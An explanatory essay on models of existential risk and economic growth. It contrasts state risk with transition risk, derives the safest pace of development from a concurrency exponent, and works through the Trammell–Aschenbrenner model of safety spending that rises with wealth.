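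Whether giving up consumption could plausibly end the dangerous period depends on the threat. It can mean banning a risky production process, which would work against a threat from large firms. A ban would work less well against a discovery that a few people could use to kill everyone, whatever the rest of the world gave up.

The objection about ideal policy also stands. Trammell and Aschenbrenner list it among their caveats and cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that real policy on existential risk is far from optimal.

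Even if every assumption holds, the danger declines slowly. In the main simulation, the hazard rate peaks at about 0.18% a year, or roughly 16% a century. In the long run it falls by 0.4% a year, halving about every 170 years, so it takes around 1,800 years after the peak to reach the upper bound on natural risk. Doubling the rate of economic growth would double the long-run rate of decline, but the dangerous period would still last for many centuries.

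## Risk that comes from developing new technology

The forum reader who expected a thousand-year halt to bring the hazard rate close to zero was riceissa, replying in 2019 to the first draft that Aschenbrenner had posted under the username leopold. The reader also considered growth so fast that the world reaches the end of technological development in an instant. In the level-only model, the world would then skip nearly all the danger. The reader thought such a burst would be very dangerous, because humanity would run through every risky invention at once.

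Both intuitions assume transition risk. The reader compared the problem to the question of whether to walk or run through the rain. Running helps in falling rain because people spend less time getting wet. If the drops hung motionless in the air, people would hit the same number over a given distance at any speed. State risk is like the falling rain because it builds up over time, while transition risk, in its simplest form, is like the hanging drops because the total doesn't depend on speed.

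Trammell replied in 2020 that the hazard rate does depend partly on "experiments that might go wrong", and that Aschenbrenner's model left them out for simplicity. He guessed that if the current hazard rate were 1% a century, most of that would come from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate, and stopping growth might lower it to 0.8%. The reader expected a much larger drop. Ord's estimates put the risk from human activity at about 19% over the next hundred years, and the reader guessed that 0.3% to 4% would remain if growth stopped now.

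These guesses are about different quantities. Halting research today would prevent an engineered pandemic in 2080, but much of the danger in 2080 would be state risk, the danger of living in a world where many people have the tools to engineer one. Transition risk is only the part of the hazard rate that disappears on the day research stops, and Trammell's 20% is a guess at that part. The reader conceded that "near zero" had been too strong. The reader also said that a halt would be more worrying if it came just after someone had invented a dangerous technology that did little for growth, but that is a worry about state risk.

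Another commenter, Alex HT, suggested that the intuition may instead come from assuming that work on safety continues during a thousand-year halt, with cleaner energy and better relations between the great powers. The hazard rate would then fall even if all the risk were state risk.

### The urn and the game of roulette

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of gray. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. People can't put a ball back, because nobody can undo an invention.

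If a black ball destroys civilization at once, drawing faster brings it forward but doesn't change the chance of eventually drawing one. But some black balls would instead create a lasting threat, such as an easy way for a small group to kill millions. Suppose such a threat raises the annual hazard rate by one percentage point until a protective technology arrives ten draws later. It adds 0.1 to cumulative risk at one draw a year, but only 0.05 at two draws a year. The urn is usually used to illustrate transition risk, but it can also represent state risk.

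In *Life and Growth* (2016), the economist Charles Jones models economic growth as a game of Russian roulette. Each round of research makes people somewhat richer but carries a small, fixed chance of killing everyone, and society can choose to stop. As people grow richer, another 2% of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, stopping research eventually becomes the best choice.

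The settings of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main simulation can be used to estimate when further growth might stop being worth the risk. They imply that a year of life today is worth about four years' consumption. Suppose that every 2% of growth carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. Growing by another 2% is worthwhile as long as the extra consumption is worth more than 0.1% of the value of being alive, which holds until a year of life is worth twenty years' consumption. With the simulation's utility curvature of 1.5, this happens once consumption has risen to about 13.5 times today's level. That would take another 130 years at 2% growth or 65 years at 4%, and the chance of surviving until then is 88% in both cases. If every 2% of growth carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, society should already have stopped growing.

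This is an illustration, not a forecast, and its result depends on assuming that society can only play or stop. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's more general model, people can also give up consumption to make each step safer, and a complete halt is the best plan only when the model's parameters take exact values.

### How strongly risk depends on the pace

Jones assumes that the risk of a step does not depend on how fast the steps come. To relax this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on the pace as well as the level of technology:

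δ = δ̄ A^α Ȧ^ζ

Their full version also has a factor for safety spending, which stays constant here. The constant δ̄ sets the overall scale of the danger. The exponent α determines whether later technologies are more dangerous to develop than earlier ones. The concurrency exponent, ζ, determines how strongly the hazard rate rises with the pace. If ζ is zero, the hazard rate doesn't depend on the pace, and only state risk is left. If ζ is above zero, the hazard rate is zero whenever technology isn't advancing, as the forum reader expected.

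Adding up the hazard level by level, as before, gives each small range dA a contribution of

δ × dA/Ȧ = δ̄ A^α Ȧ^(ζ−1) dA.

Multiplying the pace by m at every level in some range multiplies each level's contribution, and therefore the range's total, by m^(ζ−1). On a graph of the hazard rate over time, that stretch becomes m times narrower, because the world gets through it sooner, and m^ζ times higher. The forum reader asked why Aschenbrenner's curve narrowed without growing taller. It does grow taller if ζ is above zero, and at ζ = 1 the two changes cancel, so the total stays the same.

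For a doubling of the pace, the results are:

| Concurrency exponent ζ | Hazard rate while crossing the range | Time spent in the range | Cumulative risk from the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (state risk only) | unchanged | half | × 0.5 |
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | half | × 0.71 |
| 1 | × 2 | half | × 1 |
| 2 | × 4 | half | × 2 |

The gap widens with larger accelerations. At ten times the ordinary pace, the factor is 0.32 for ζ = 0.5 and 10 for ζ = 2. The forum reader's instant leap to the end of growth is the limit as m goes to infinity. It removes all the risk if ζ is below 1 and makes catastrophe certain if ζ is above 1. At ζ = 1, all the risk falls at once, so a world with a 65% chance of long-run survival would face an immediate 35% chance of catastrophe.

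An acceleration can therefore lower cumulative transition risk, but only if experiments are safer when they overlap. Knowing that new technology is dangerous isn't enough to tell whether acceleration would lower this risk. Knowing that the hazard rate rises when progress speeds up isn't enough either, because the rate rises in every row of the table except ζ = 0. Acceleration lowers cumulative risk only if the pace rises by a larger factor than the hazard rate.

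Economic growth in the leading countries has been fairly steady for a long time, so if a "step" means, say, a 2% improvement, the number of steps each year has hardly changed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that anyone who thinks all risk is transition risk and that the hazard rate has risen must therefore think each step has become more dangerous. That is quite plausible, since few nineteenth-century inventions could have killed everyone. But if each step keeps getting more dangerous and nobody does anything about it, cumulative risk is infinite under steady growth.

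### When experiments are more dangerous together

A concurrency exponent of 1 means that every experiment carries a separate risk. If a hundred laboratories each run one experiment with a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is just under 1%, the same as if a single laboratory ran the hundred experiments one after another over a century.

The exponent is below 1 when dangers overlap. Suppose each new technique in biology can be misused for a few years before defenders learn to counter it, and a terrorist group will use any such technique it finds. If ten techniques arrive at once instead of one after another, the group has more options but needs only one. The annual risk is then less than ten times as high and lasts a tenth as long, so the total risk is lower.

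Overlap can also make protection cheaper. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which lowers the risk from every biological experiment by the same proportion, however many are under way. A city that runs two such experiments in the same year pays for one year of careful monitoring instead of two. Safety equipment inside laboratories does not bring this saving, because two laboratories need two sets. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their formula overstates the savings from overlap and call their model "in no sense a thorough study" of transition risk.

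There are better-known reasons to expect an exponent above 1. A country may have a limited number of qualified inspectors, so if the number of laboratories doubles in a year, each gets half the attention. A hospital system that could contain one outbreak might fail to contain two at once. Firms racing to finish may test less. Two new technologies that are harmless separately could be dangerous in combination, and both could be in use before anybody has had time to study how they interact.

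The most general reason is that people learn from their mistakes. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, an essay on the risks of transformative technology, recounts the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which the United States set off a thermonuclear bomb on Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons but got 15, because they had wrongly treated one of the forms of lithium in the fuel as nearly inert. Unexpected fallout caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Designers could allow for the mistake in later tests, but they could not have done so for a similar bomb set off the same morning.

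Running experiments at the same time can be much riskier than running them one after another. Suppose that ten experiments rest on one assumption, which has a 1% chance of being false. If it is false, each experiment has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 50% chance of failing in a harmless but obvious way, after which people call off the rest. The total risk is about 0.17% if the experiments run one after another, because a harmless failure usually comes first and stops the rest. If they all run at once, the risk is 0.65%. The pace is then ten times as high and the cumulative risk almost four times as high, which corresponds to a concurrency exponent of about 1.6.

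Running the experiments in sequence lowers the risk only if a failure can serve as a warning. If the failures were either catastrophic or invisible, nobody would learn anything from running them in order, and the risk would be the same as if they ran at the same time. Sequence also helps little if a laboratory starts the second experiment before anyone has analyzed the first.

A single exponent probably also can't describe every pace. Ten experiments spread over a decade probably don't interfere with each other, so the exponent would be close to 1. Once inspectors have more work than they can do, the exponent could rise well above 1. If so, experience at today's pace would be little help in estimating the danger of going ten times as fast.

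### Why stopping differs from slowing down

In the level-only model, stagnation makes catastrophe certain. With transition risk alone, stagnation is the safest path, because a world that never develops anything new runs no further risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that slowing down gets none of this benefit, because a slower world still reaches every level of technology, only later.

Suppose that ζ is 1 and that 300 more steps lie ahead, one a year, each with a 0.1% risk. Humanity's chance of surviving all of them is 74%. If it stops for good after the first hundred, its chance is 90%. If it takes all 300 steps at half speed, they take 600 years and its chance is again 74%. The slower world is still better off for a long time. After 300 years it has an 86% chance of being alive, against 74% at full speed, and if it does perish, it will have lasted twice as long on average. Similarly,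 if growth resumes after the thousand-year halt in the forum reader's example, the halt gives humanity a thousand safe years but doesn't change its chance of surviving in the long run.

When ζ is below 1, the contrast between slowing and stopping is sharper. With ζ = 0.5, slowing the same 300 steps to a hundredth of the pace cuts the hazard rate to a tenth but makes the steps take a hundred times as long. Cumulative risk therefore rises from 0.3 to 3, and the chance of survival falls from 74% to 5%. Stopping completely would raise the chance of survival to 100%.

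Total risk rises steadily as the pace of development slows, yet a complete halt eliminates the risk. This happens because a slower world takes much longer to complete the same steps. At a hundredth of the ordinary pace, the 300 steps take 30,000 years, and over the first 3,000 of those years the slow world accumulates less risk than the ordinary world does over all 300 steps. Someone concerned only with the next few thousand years can therefore treat a very slow pace as a halt.

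Once existing technology poses any risk, a permanent halt is no longer safe. Still, at 0.3% a century, the lowest figure in the forum reader's range, a civilization that stopped would have even odds of lasting about 23,000 years. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) assumes a concurrency exponent of 1 for AI, so that slowing down adds state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged, while a pause suspends only the transition risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) makes the same assumption.

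A halt that ends in a rush adds transition risk if ζ is above 1, meaning that experiments are more dangerous when done together. Compare a world that makes one step a year for twenty years with a world that stands still for ten years and then makes two steps a year for the next ten. Both end at the same level. With ζ = 2, the second world's hazard rate during its busy decade is four times the first world's, so its cumulative transition risk is double. With ζ = 1 the two worlds face the same risk, and with ζ = 0.5 the second faces about 30% less. If ζ is above 1, a pause that firms use to stockpile projects for the day it ends could therefore leave the world worse off than no pause.

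### The safest pace

The real world has both kinds of risk. Take a fixed stretch of technology, and let v be the pace at which the world crosses it, with v = 1 for today's pace. Write h for the cumulative state risk that the stretch would carry at today's pace, and k for its cumulative transition risk. State risk changes by the factor 1/v and transition risk by the factor v^(ζ−1), so the total is

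X(v) = h/v + k v^(ζ−1).

If ζ is below 1, both terms shrink as v rises. At ζ = 1 the transition term stays fixed and the state term shrinks. In either case, faster is always safer. If ζ is above 1, the terms pull in opposite directions, and the total has a lowest point. Setting the derivative, −h/v² + (ζ−1)k v^(ζ−2), to zero gives

v^ζ = h / ((ζ−1)k).

For example, suppose the stretch is the progress of one ordinary century. At today's assumed hazard rate of 0.1% a year, state risk would be h = 0.10. Suppose also that transition risk is half that, k = 0.05, and that ζ = 2. The values of k and ζ are invented because no measurements of them exist.

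| Pace (today = 1) | State risk | Transition risk | Total | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.400 | 0.0125 | 0.41 | 66% |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.15 | 86.1% |
| 1.41 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.141 | 86.8% |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.15 | 86.1% |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.200 | 0.225 | 80% |

The safest pace is about 1.41 (the square root of two) times today's. Any pace between today's and twice today's gives almost the same chance of survival. But moving at a quarter of the safest pace, or at four times it, would roughly double cumulative risk from its minimum, to about 0.30.

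Speeding up a little from today's pace lowers total risk if state risk, h, is larger than (ζ−1)k, where k is transition risk. With ζ = 2, state risk must be larger than transition risk, and with ζ = 3, it must be more than twice as large.

This fits the claim in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's revised paper that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. The condition that 2PM quotes from the revision, a hazard rate "strictly convex in the rate of experimentation", corresponds here to ζ > 1. In the formula, v is positive whenever h is.

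The safest pace could be positive but still very low. If state risk were a hundredth of transition risk and ζ were 2, the safest pace would be a tenth of today's, which most people would call a drastic slowdown. The claim that the safest pace may be high therefore requires state risk to be large compared with transition risk, or ζ to be close to 1.

The illustration is sensitive to both ζ and the danger of existing technology. With h and k unchanged, the safest pace is about fifteen times today's if ζ is 1.1, two and a half times if it is 1.5, and exactly today's if it is 3. At ζ = 2, the safest pace is double today's if Trammell's guess is right and 80% of the present hazard rate is state risk, but between a quarter and nine-tenths of today's if h is in the forum reader's range of 0.3% to 4% a century and k stays at 0.05. All these figures assume that future levels of technology will be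 no more dangerous to live with than today's. If they are more dangerous, h is larger and the safest pace is higher.

A world that could choose its pace would also do better to vary it over the century. The formula applies to each part of the stretch separately, so the safest pace is fast where most of the risk comes from staying put and slow where most of it comes from the next step. Suppose that h is 0.01 and k is 0.04 in the first half of the stretch, and h is 0.09 and k is 0.01 in the second half. The totals are the same as before. The safest course is to cross the first half at half today's pace and the second at three times today's pace, which lowers cumulative risk to 0.10 and raises the chance of surviving the stretch to 90%. The best uniform pace lowers the risk only from 0.15 to 0.141. The order of developments is the same in every case, so the gain comes only from timing.

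Nobody knows in advance which steps are dangerous, so a policy of slowing down before dangerous steps is limited by how well people can recognize them. Castle Bravo suggests that even the specialists who take a step can misjudge it badly.

If society responds to faster progress by spending more on safety, an acceleration can lower transition risk even at exponents somewhat above 1.

### Sorting the dangers

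People often disagree about whether faster growth lowers risk because they have different dangers in mind. For each danger, it helps to ask whether it would persist if all research stopped, and whether it would be greater if the same developments came twice as fast.

Nuclear weapons are mostly a state risk, because the arsenals would remain even if every laboratory closed. *Book Review*, a forum post about Aschenbrenner's paper, gives the example of a 0.2% annual chance of nuclear war, which adds up to about 18% over a century, although not every nuclear war would be an existential catastrophe. The post argues that the case for growth holds mostly for static risks like this and less for transition risks.

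The state in question is the existence of the weapons, not the knowledge of how to make them. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3*, another forum post on Aschenbrenner's model, suggests that a civilization could quite safely know how to build nuclear weapons if it never built any, but calls this a speculative judgment. If it is right, disarmament could lower the hazard rate even if the knowledge remained. But a country that knows how to rebuild its arsenal might do so in a crisis, so the knowledge is probably not harmless.

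Developing the atomic bomb carried transition risks. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos studied whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire and concluded that it would not. Any remaining doubt about that test ended once it was over, and the continued existence of nuclear weapons has not revived it. The Castle Bravo test posed the same type of risk on a smaller scale.

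A single experiment on an engineered pathogen can create both a transition risk and a lasting one. Suppose a laboratory gives a virus a dangerous new property, with a one in 10,000 chance that it escapes during the work and causes a catastrophe. Publishing the method then adds one in 100,000 to the annual risk of catastrophe, because others can copy it. After ten years the cumulative risk from copying equals the risk of the original escape, and after a century it is ten times as large, unless a vaccine or another defense removes the danger first. People who regard frontier virology as a transition risk may be thinking only of the escape. Faster progress would not reduce the risk of escape, and could increase it if inspectors were overstretched, but it would bring defenses sooner and so shorten the period when copies are dangerous.

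A laboratory accident is a state risk if it involves a pathogen that scientists have handled for decades, because that routine work would go on without any new discoveries. It is a transition risk if it happens in an experiment that nobody has tried before.

High-energy physics experiments come closest to pure transition risk. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, some people feared that its collisions might create a black hole or a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists at CERN, the laboratory that runs it, answered that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and other bodies at still higher energies for billions of years without any such effect. Any risk from such an experiment would come with the first collisions at a new energy. Never building the machine would avoid that risk, and building it ten years later would only delay it by ten years. The cosmic-ray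 argument would not cover collisions at energies never reached in nature, but any danger from those would also come from the step of running the experiment.

Climate change fits neither category neatly. The danger depends on the stock of greenhouse gases in the air, which grows as people burn fuel, whether or not they invent anything new. If technology froze and the economy carried on as before, the hazard would rise every year, whereas in the level-only model it would stay constant. Trammell rightly counts the existing instability of the climate among the risks that a halt to growth would leave in place, but a halt to new technology alone would also prevent the development of cheaper clean energy. Faster technological progress probably lowers this risk, while faster growth with the same technology raises it. Rapid warming is also harder to adapt to than slow warming, so the pace of emissions,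 rather than of research, adds a danger of its own.

Attempts to fix the climate bring back transition risk. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight might have unforeseen effects, and its first large-scale use would be the kind of step the urn represents. It would also create a new state risk, because if the spraying stopped suddenly while greenhouse gas levels were still high, the warming it had masked would arrive within years. A society considering this would have reason to go slowly before starting, and then to develop a way to stop safely as fast as it could.

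## Safety spending that rises with wealth

So far, the hazard rate has depended on technology and its pace, with safety spending fixed. But a richer society may choose to spend more on safety, because its members would miss a dollar less and have more to lose in a catastrophe. Economists study this choice by imagining a planner who sets policy for everyone to maximize their welfare over time.

If technology makes the world more dangerous, and the planner's safety spending starts late but then outpaces the danger, the hazard rate first rises and later falls. This pattern is called the existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with the environmental Kuznets curve, the idea that pollution rises as a poor country industrializes and falls once its people can afford to clean up. Growth makes the planner willing to pay for safety, which is a more accurate description than 2PM's "growth builds its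 own seatbelts".

The mechanism assumes that people buy more safety as they get richer. The evidence for this is indirect. For example, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* cites the rising share of spending that goes to health and the sharp rise in research on alternative energy.

### How quickly extra consumption loses its value

The curvature of utility, γ, measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. If someone consumes C, the value of one more dollar is proportional to C^(−γ). Suppose a person's consumption quadruples:

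| Curvature γ | Value of an extra dollar | Value of an extra 1% of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | half as much | twice as much |
| 1 | a quarter | the same |
| 1.5 | an eighth | half as much |
| 2 | a sixteenth | a quarter |

An extra dollar is worth less to the richer person in every row. But the last column matters more for safety, because 1% of consumption is more dollars in a richer society. Giving up that 1% hurts a rich society more than a poor one if γ is below 1, and less if γ is above 1.

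A curvature above 1 also puts a ceiling on well-being, because the gains from further consumption shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main simulation uses 1.5, which they regard as a central estimate from macroeconomics. Combined with their other settings, this implies that people today already have about two-thirds of the well-being that unlimited consumption could give them. If consumption quadrupled, the value of a year of life would rise from four years' consumption to about ten years' consumption at the new level.

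Models in which growth does not make safety more valuable relative to consumption can reach different conclusions. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* gives each unit of AI services the same weight at every date, and contrasts this with models in which growth does have that effect.

### The 2020 model: two kinds of goods

In Aschenbrenner's original model, the economy produces consumption goods, C, and safety goods, H. Safety goods lower the risk of catastrophe, and range from pollution control to better locks on nuclear weapons. Each sector has its own workers, who make the goods, and its own scientists, whose discoveries make those workers more productive. Society decides how many people become scientists, and how to divide both scientists and workers between the two sectors.

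The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ C^ε / H^η,

where ε measures how strongly consumption raises risk and η how strongly safety goods lower it. (Aschenbrenner writes β for η, but β has another meaning in the later model.) Both C and H are totals for the whole world. Aschenbrenner reasons that the danger of a nuclear winter, for example, depends on how many weapons exist and not on how many there are per person.

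If society always keeps the same fraction of its people in each sector, consumption and safety goods grow at the same rate in the long run, and survival depends on whether ε is smaller than η. Suppose total output of each grows by 3% a year. If ε exceeds η by 0.5, the hazard rate rises by 1.5% a year and catastrophe is certain. If ε is smaller by 0.5, the hazard rate falls by 1.5% a year and survival is possible. If the two are equal, the hazard rate stays constant and catastrophe is still certain eventually.

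Provided γ is above 1, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as consumption grows, so a planner would move people into safety work rather than keep the fractions fixed. The planner does this despite being impatient and giving no special weight to the distant future. Consumption then grows more slowly than it could, and safety goods grow faster than consumption.

Aschenbrenner finds that the hazard rate falls exponentially to zero if ε is no larger than η and γ is high enough. If ε is moderately larger than η, the hazard rate can rise for a time and then fall, and survival is still possible. But if ε is much larger and the returns to research diminish quickly, no reallocation can prevent an eventual catastrophe.

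The hazard equation gives a rough upper limit on ε. Suppose the population grows by 1% a year, η is 1, and society freezes consumption per person and puts nearly everything else into safety. Total consumption still grows by 1% a year, which raises the hazard rate by ε × 1% a year. If research raises safety goods per person by 1% a year, their total grows by 2%, so the hazard rate falls only if ε is below 2. If discoveries become harder to make and safety goods per person grow by only 0.25% a year, ε must be below 1.25. Above these limits, the hazard rate would fall only if consumption per person kept falling.

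Thorstad objected that technology, not consumption, drives the worst risks, and the later model puts technology into the hazard rate directly.

### The 2024 model: one choice

Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave out the scientists. The technology level, A, now also measures how much society could consume if it spent nothing on safety, and it grows at a constant rate g whatever the planner does. The planner chooses x, the share of this potential that people actually consume, so that

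C = A x.

The rest, 1 − x, is safety spending. It includes money for services such as pandemic detection, but also output that society forgoes by banning a risky production process. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β.

Here α measures how much the hazard rate rises as technology advances, if people keep consuming the same share x of their potential. The exponent β measures how much consuming a smaller share lowers the hazard rate. In the main simulation, α is 1 and β is 2, so halving x cuts the hazard rate by three quarters.

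Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that society can always offset the danger by consuming less, which requires β to be larger than α. They also require β to be above 1, so safety spending has diminishing returns. With β = 2, giving up the first tenth of potential consumption removes 19% of the original risk, and the next tenth removes 17%.

The planner maximizes

∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) S(t) u(C(t)) dt, with u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ),

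where S(t) is the probability of surviving to date t, u is well-being, and ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. (If γ is exactly 1, u is the logarithm of C.) Death counts as zero. At the simulation's discount rate of 2% a year, a year of life five centuries from now counts about 1/22,000 as much as a year of life today. The planner therefore cares very little about surviving forever, and any long-run survival in this model comes from concern about the next century or so.

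To choose x, the planner compares the cost of giving up 1% of consumption now with the benefit. The cost in well-being is 1% of C^(1−γ). The benefit is that the hazard rate falls by β%, which protects the value of the future, v. At the best choice the two are equal:

C^(1−γ) = β δ v.

If the cost is still larger than the benefit when x is 1, the planner spends nothing on safety.

### Why the planner waits

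With the simulation's settings, the future is worth about 210 years of today's consumption. If people give up 1% of a year's consumption, that year's hazard rate falls by 2%, from 0.108% to 0.105%. Multiplied by 210 years, this reduction is worth about 0.45% of a year's consumption, less than half of what people gave up.

Safety spending becomes more worthwhile every year because the hazard rate rises with technology, so a 2% cut removes more risk, and because the future becomes more valuable relative to present consumption. About 25 years from now, the hazard rate reaches 0.18% and the future is worth about 280 years of consumption. Giving up 1% of consumption then buys safety worth the same amount. After this threshold date, the planner gives up a growing share of potential consumption.

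The hazard rate turns down as soon as spending starts. Rearranging the planner's condition gives

δ = C^(1−γ) / (β v).

Before the threshold date, the hazard rate rises at αg, or 2% a year. After that date, consumption keeps growing, so with γ above 1 the numerator falls, while the denominator grows because the value of the future rises. The hazard rate therefore peaks sharply at the threshold date.

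In the model, society spends nothing on safety until the danger peaks, which is not very realistic. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that safety spending has probably risen over the past century while the hazard rate also rose, and show that a small change to the model can reproduce this. If the first dollar spent on safety is extremely effective, the planner starts spending early, but the hazard rate still rises for a while. The long-run results stay the same.

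A more serious concern is that waiting may not be the best policy today. In an appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner use an estimate by Shulman and Thornley that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would lower the risk of catastrophe in that decade from 1.85% to at most 1.75%. That would cut risk by about 5% for about 0.06% of world consumption, which implies a β of about 87 instead of 2. With β at 87 and the other settings unchanged, the threshold date would already have passed. The planner would now give up about 3.5% of potential consumption to reduce the hazard rate by about 95%.

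An exponent that high probably doesn't hold for large amounts of spending, since it would mean that giving up 1% of consumption removes 58% of existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the estimate only to support their assumption of diminishing returns. But if even the first small amounts of spending are that effective, a planner should not wait 25 years. Jones also finds a case for spending now in a 2025 paper that Leigh discusses. Even if future generations are given no value, spending 1% of GDP a year to reduce existential risk from AI is justified in some of his calibrations, and his baseline figure is above 8%.

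Actual spending is far lower. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this a large underestimate of safety spending as they define it, because it leaves out efforts aimed mainly at smaller disasters and the output lost to regulation.

### Why survival requires a curvature above 1

Whether the hazard rate falls to zero depends on how fast the value of the future grows. If γ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling, so the value of the future also has one, 1/(ρ(γ − 1)). With the simulation's settings, this ceiling is 100, compared with a value of about 70 today. Once the value of the future is close to its ceiling, the hazard rate falls in proportion to C^(1−γ), so at γ = 1.5 it halves every time consumption quadruples. Because consumption grows exponentially, the hazard rate falls exponentially,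 and cumulative risk is finite.

If γ is below 1, well-being has no ceiling. The value of the future keeps rising, but so does the well-being lost by giving up 1% of consumption. The two eventually grow at the same rate, so the planner accepts a constant hazard rate forever, and a catastrophe is eventually certain.

At γ = 1, the hazard rate falls towards zero, but too slowly to stop the chance of survival from falling towards zero as well. With the simulation's other settings, the hazard rate is eventually about 1/t after t years. The cumulative hazard between year 10,000 and year 20,000 is then about 0.69, so civilization has a roughly 50% chance of surviving that period. It has the same chance of surviving from year 20,000 to year 40,000, and each further doubling halves the overall chance of survival again.

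These results do not depend much on the exact hazard function. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that, for a wide class of functions with γ above 1, the hazard rate falls to zero whenever consumption grows without limit. For some functions, the planner instead stops consumption growth at a finite level, and then the hazard rate typically doesn't fall to zero.

### A peak followed by a long decline

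The simulation's settings (ρ = 0.02, γ = 1.5, g = 0.02, α = 1 and β = 2) imply the following path:

| Years from now | Potential consumption (today = 1) | Share consumed | Actual consumption (today = 1) | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.11% |
| 25 | 1.6 | 100% | 1.6 | 0.18% |
| 50 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.0 | 0.16% |
| 100 | 7.4 | 39% | 2.9 | 0.12% |
| 200 | 55 | 11% | 6.3 | 0.08% |
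| 400 | 2,980 | 1% | 30 | 0.03% |

The hazard rate doesn't return to today's level for about 130 years. Its long-run rate of decline is

g (β − α)(γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1),

which is 2% × 0.5 / 2.5, or 0.4% a year. Two steps produce this low figure. The planner lets consumption grow by only 0.8% a year, because most of the 2% growth in technology goes to safety. The hazard rate then falls at γ − 1, or half, of the rate at which consumption grows.

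Most of the danger therefore comes after the peak of the Kuznets curve, even though the hazard rate is falling by then. Cumulative risk from today onward is about 0.43, which gives the 65% chance of survival. Only about 8% of that risk falls in the 25 years before the hazard rate turns down, and half of it falls more than 160 years from now.

A 65% chance of survival also requires society to give up about 60% of its potential consumption a century from now and almost 90% two centuries from now. People would still be richer than they are today, which is why the planner considers the sacrifice worthwhile. But the 65% figure is not a forecast for a society that spends a few percent of its income on safety.

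If γ is set to 2 instead, the hazard rate eventually falls by 0.67% a year, and if β is set to 3, by 0.57%. However cheap safety becomes, the decline can't exceed (γ − 1)g, or 1% a year at the simulation's original curvature and growth rate, because a planner who could buy nearly all the safety they wanted would let consumption grow at almost the full 2%.

### How acceleration helps when a planner sets policy

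The ten-year leap forward would raise the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points today and by about 1.1 points when risk peaks, because the years it skipped would be more dangerous. As in the level-only model, an acceleration shortens the time spent at each level of technology, but here rising safety spending can make later levels safer.

Acceleration can also make people safer before it makes them richer. The future is worth more to a planner who expects faster growth, so the planner spends more now to protect it. If the growth rate of technology permanently doubled to 4% a year, then at the technology level where the hazard rate would otherwise peak, the value of the future would be about 5% higher and the planner would choose a hazard rate about 4% lower.

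This effect is small compared with that of the time saved. Permanently doubling the growth rate would halve cumulative risk even if the planner's policy at each technology level stayed the same, raising the chance of survival from 65% to about 81%. The extra caution adds less than one percentage point. It can't add much with these settings, because the value of the future is already well over half its ceiling.

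Before the threshold date, the planner spends nothing on safety, so a temporary 10% gain in technology raises the hazard rate by 10% while it lasts. After that date, the planner spends so much of the gain on safety that the hazard rate falls by about 2%. A recession has the opposite effect, lowering risk slightly before the threshold date and raising it slightly afterward.

### Growth compared with patience

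A planner who cared more about the future would also spend more on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare a permanent increase in the technology level with an equally large proportional cut in the discount rate. They conclude that the two can affect survival by similar amounts, and that even temporary stagnation can do as much long-term harm as a permanent fall in concern for the future.

Growth compares less favorably with patience at their own parameter values. Far in the future, doubling the technology level lowers the hazard rate at any given date by 13%, while halving the discount rate lowers it by 43%. Achieving a 43% reduction through technology alone would take a sixteenfold increase, or almost 140 years of growth at 2%. Growth and patience are equally powerful when γ equals 2 + α/(β − α), which is 3 in the simulation, and growth is more powerful only when γ is higher.

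A more patient planner would also start spending on safety sooner. At a discount rate of 1% a year instead of 2%, spending would start in about 3 years instead of 25, and the hazard rate would peak at about 0.11% instead of 0.18%.

One advantage of growth is that voters already want to become richer, whereas philosophers have argued for decades over how much weight to give future generations without agreeing. Leigh's example shows how much that weight matters. At a discount rate of 5%, one life today is worth more than eight billion lives five hundred years from now.

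For some hazard functions, a more patient planner would even stop consumption growth. Technology would continue to advance, and all of its benefits would go to safety. This gives some support to calls to end growth, but only growth in consumption.

### How slow growth can be

Stagnation still makes catastrophe certain in this model, but growth doesn't have to be exponential. Suppose that technology eventually grows like t^k, where t is time in years. This is growth that slows down, at a rate of k/t a year. The hazard rate then falls like a power of t, and cumulative risk is finite only if

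k > (β + γ − 1) / ((β − α)(γ − 1)).

The December 2024 paper prints α − β in the denominator, which is evidently a mistake because it would make the bound negative. With the simulation's settings, k must be larger than 5. Technology growing like t⁶ would be enough, even though its growth rate would fall to 0.6% a year after a thousand years. A world whose technology rose by the same absolute amount every year (k = 1) would eventually perish.

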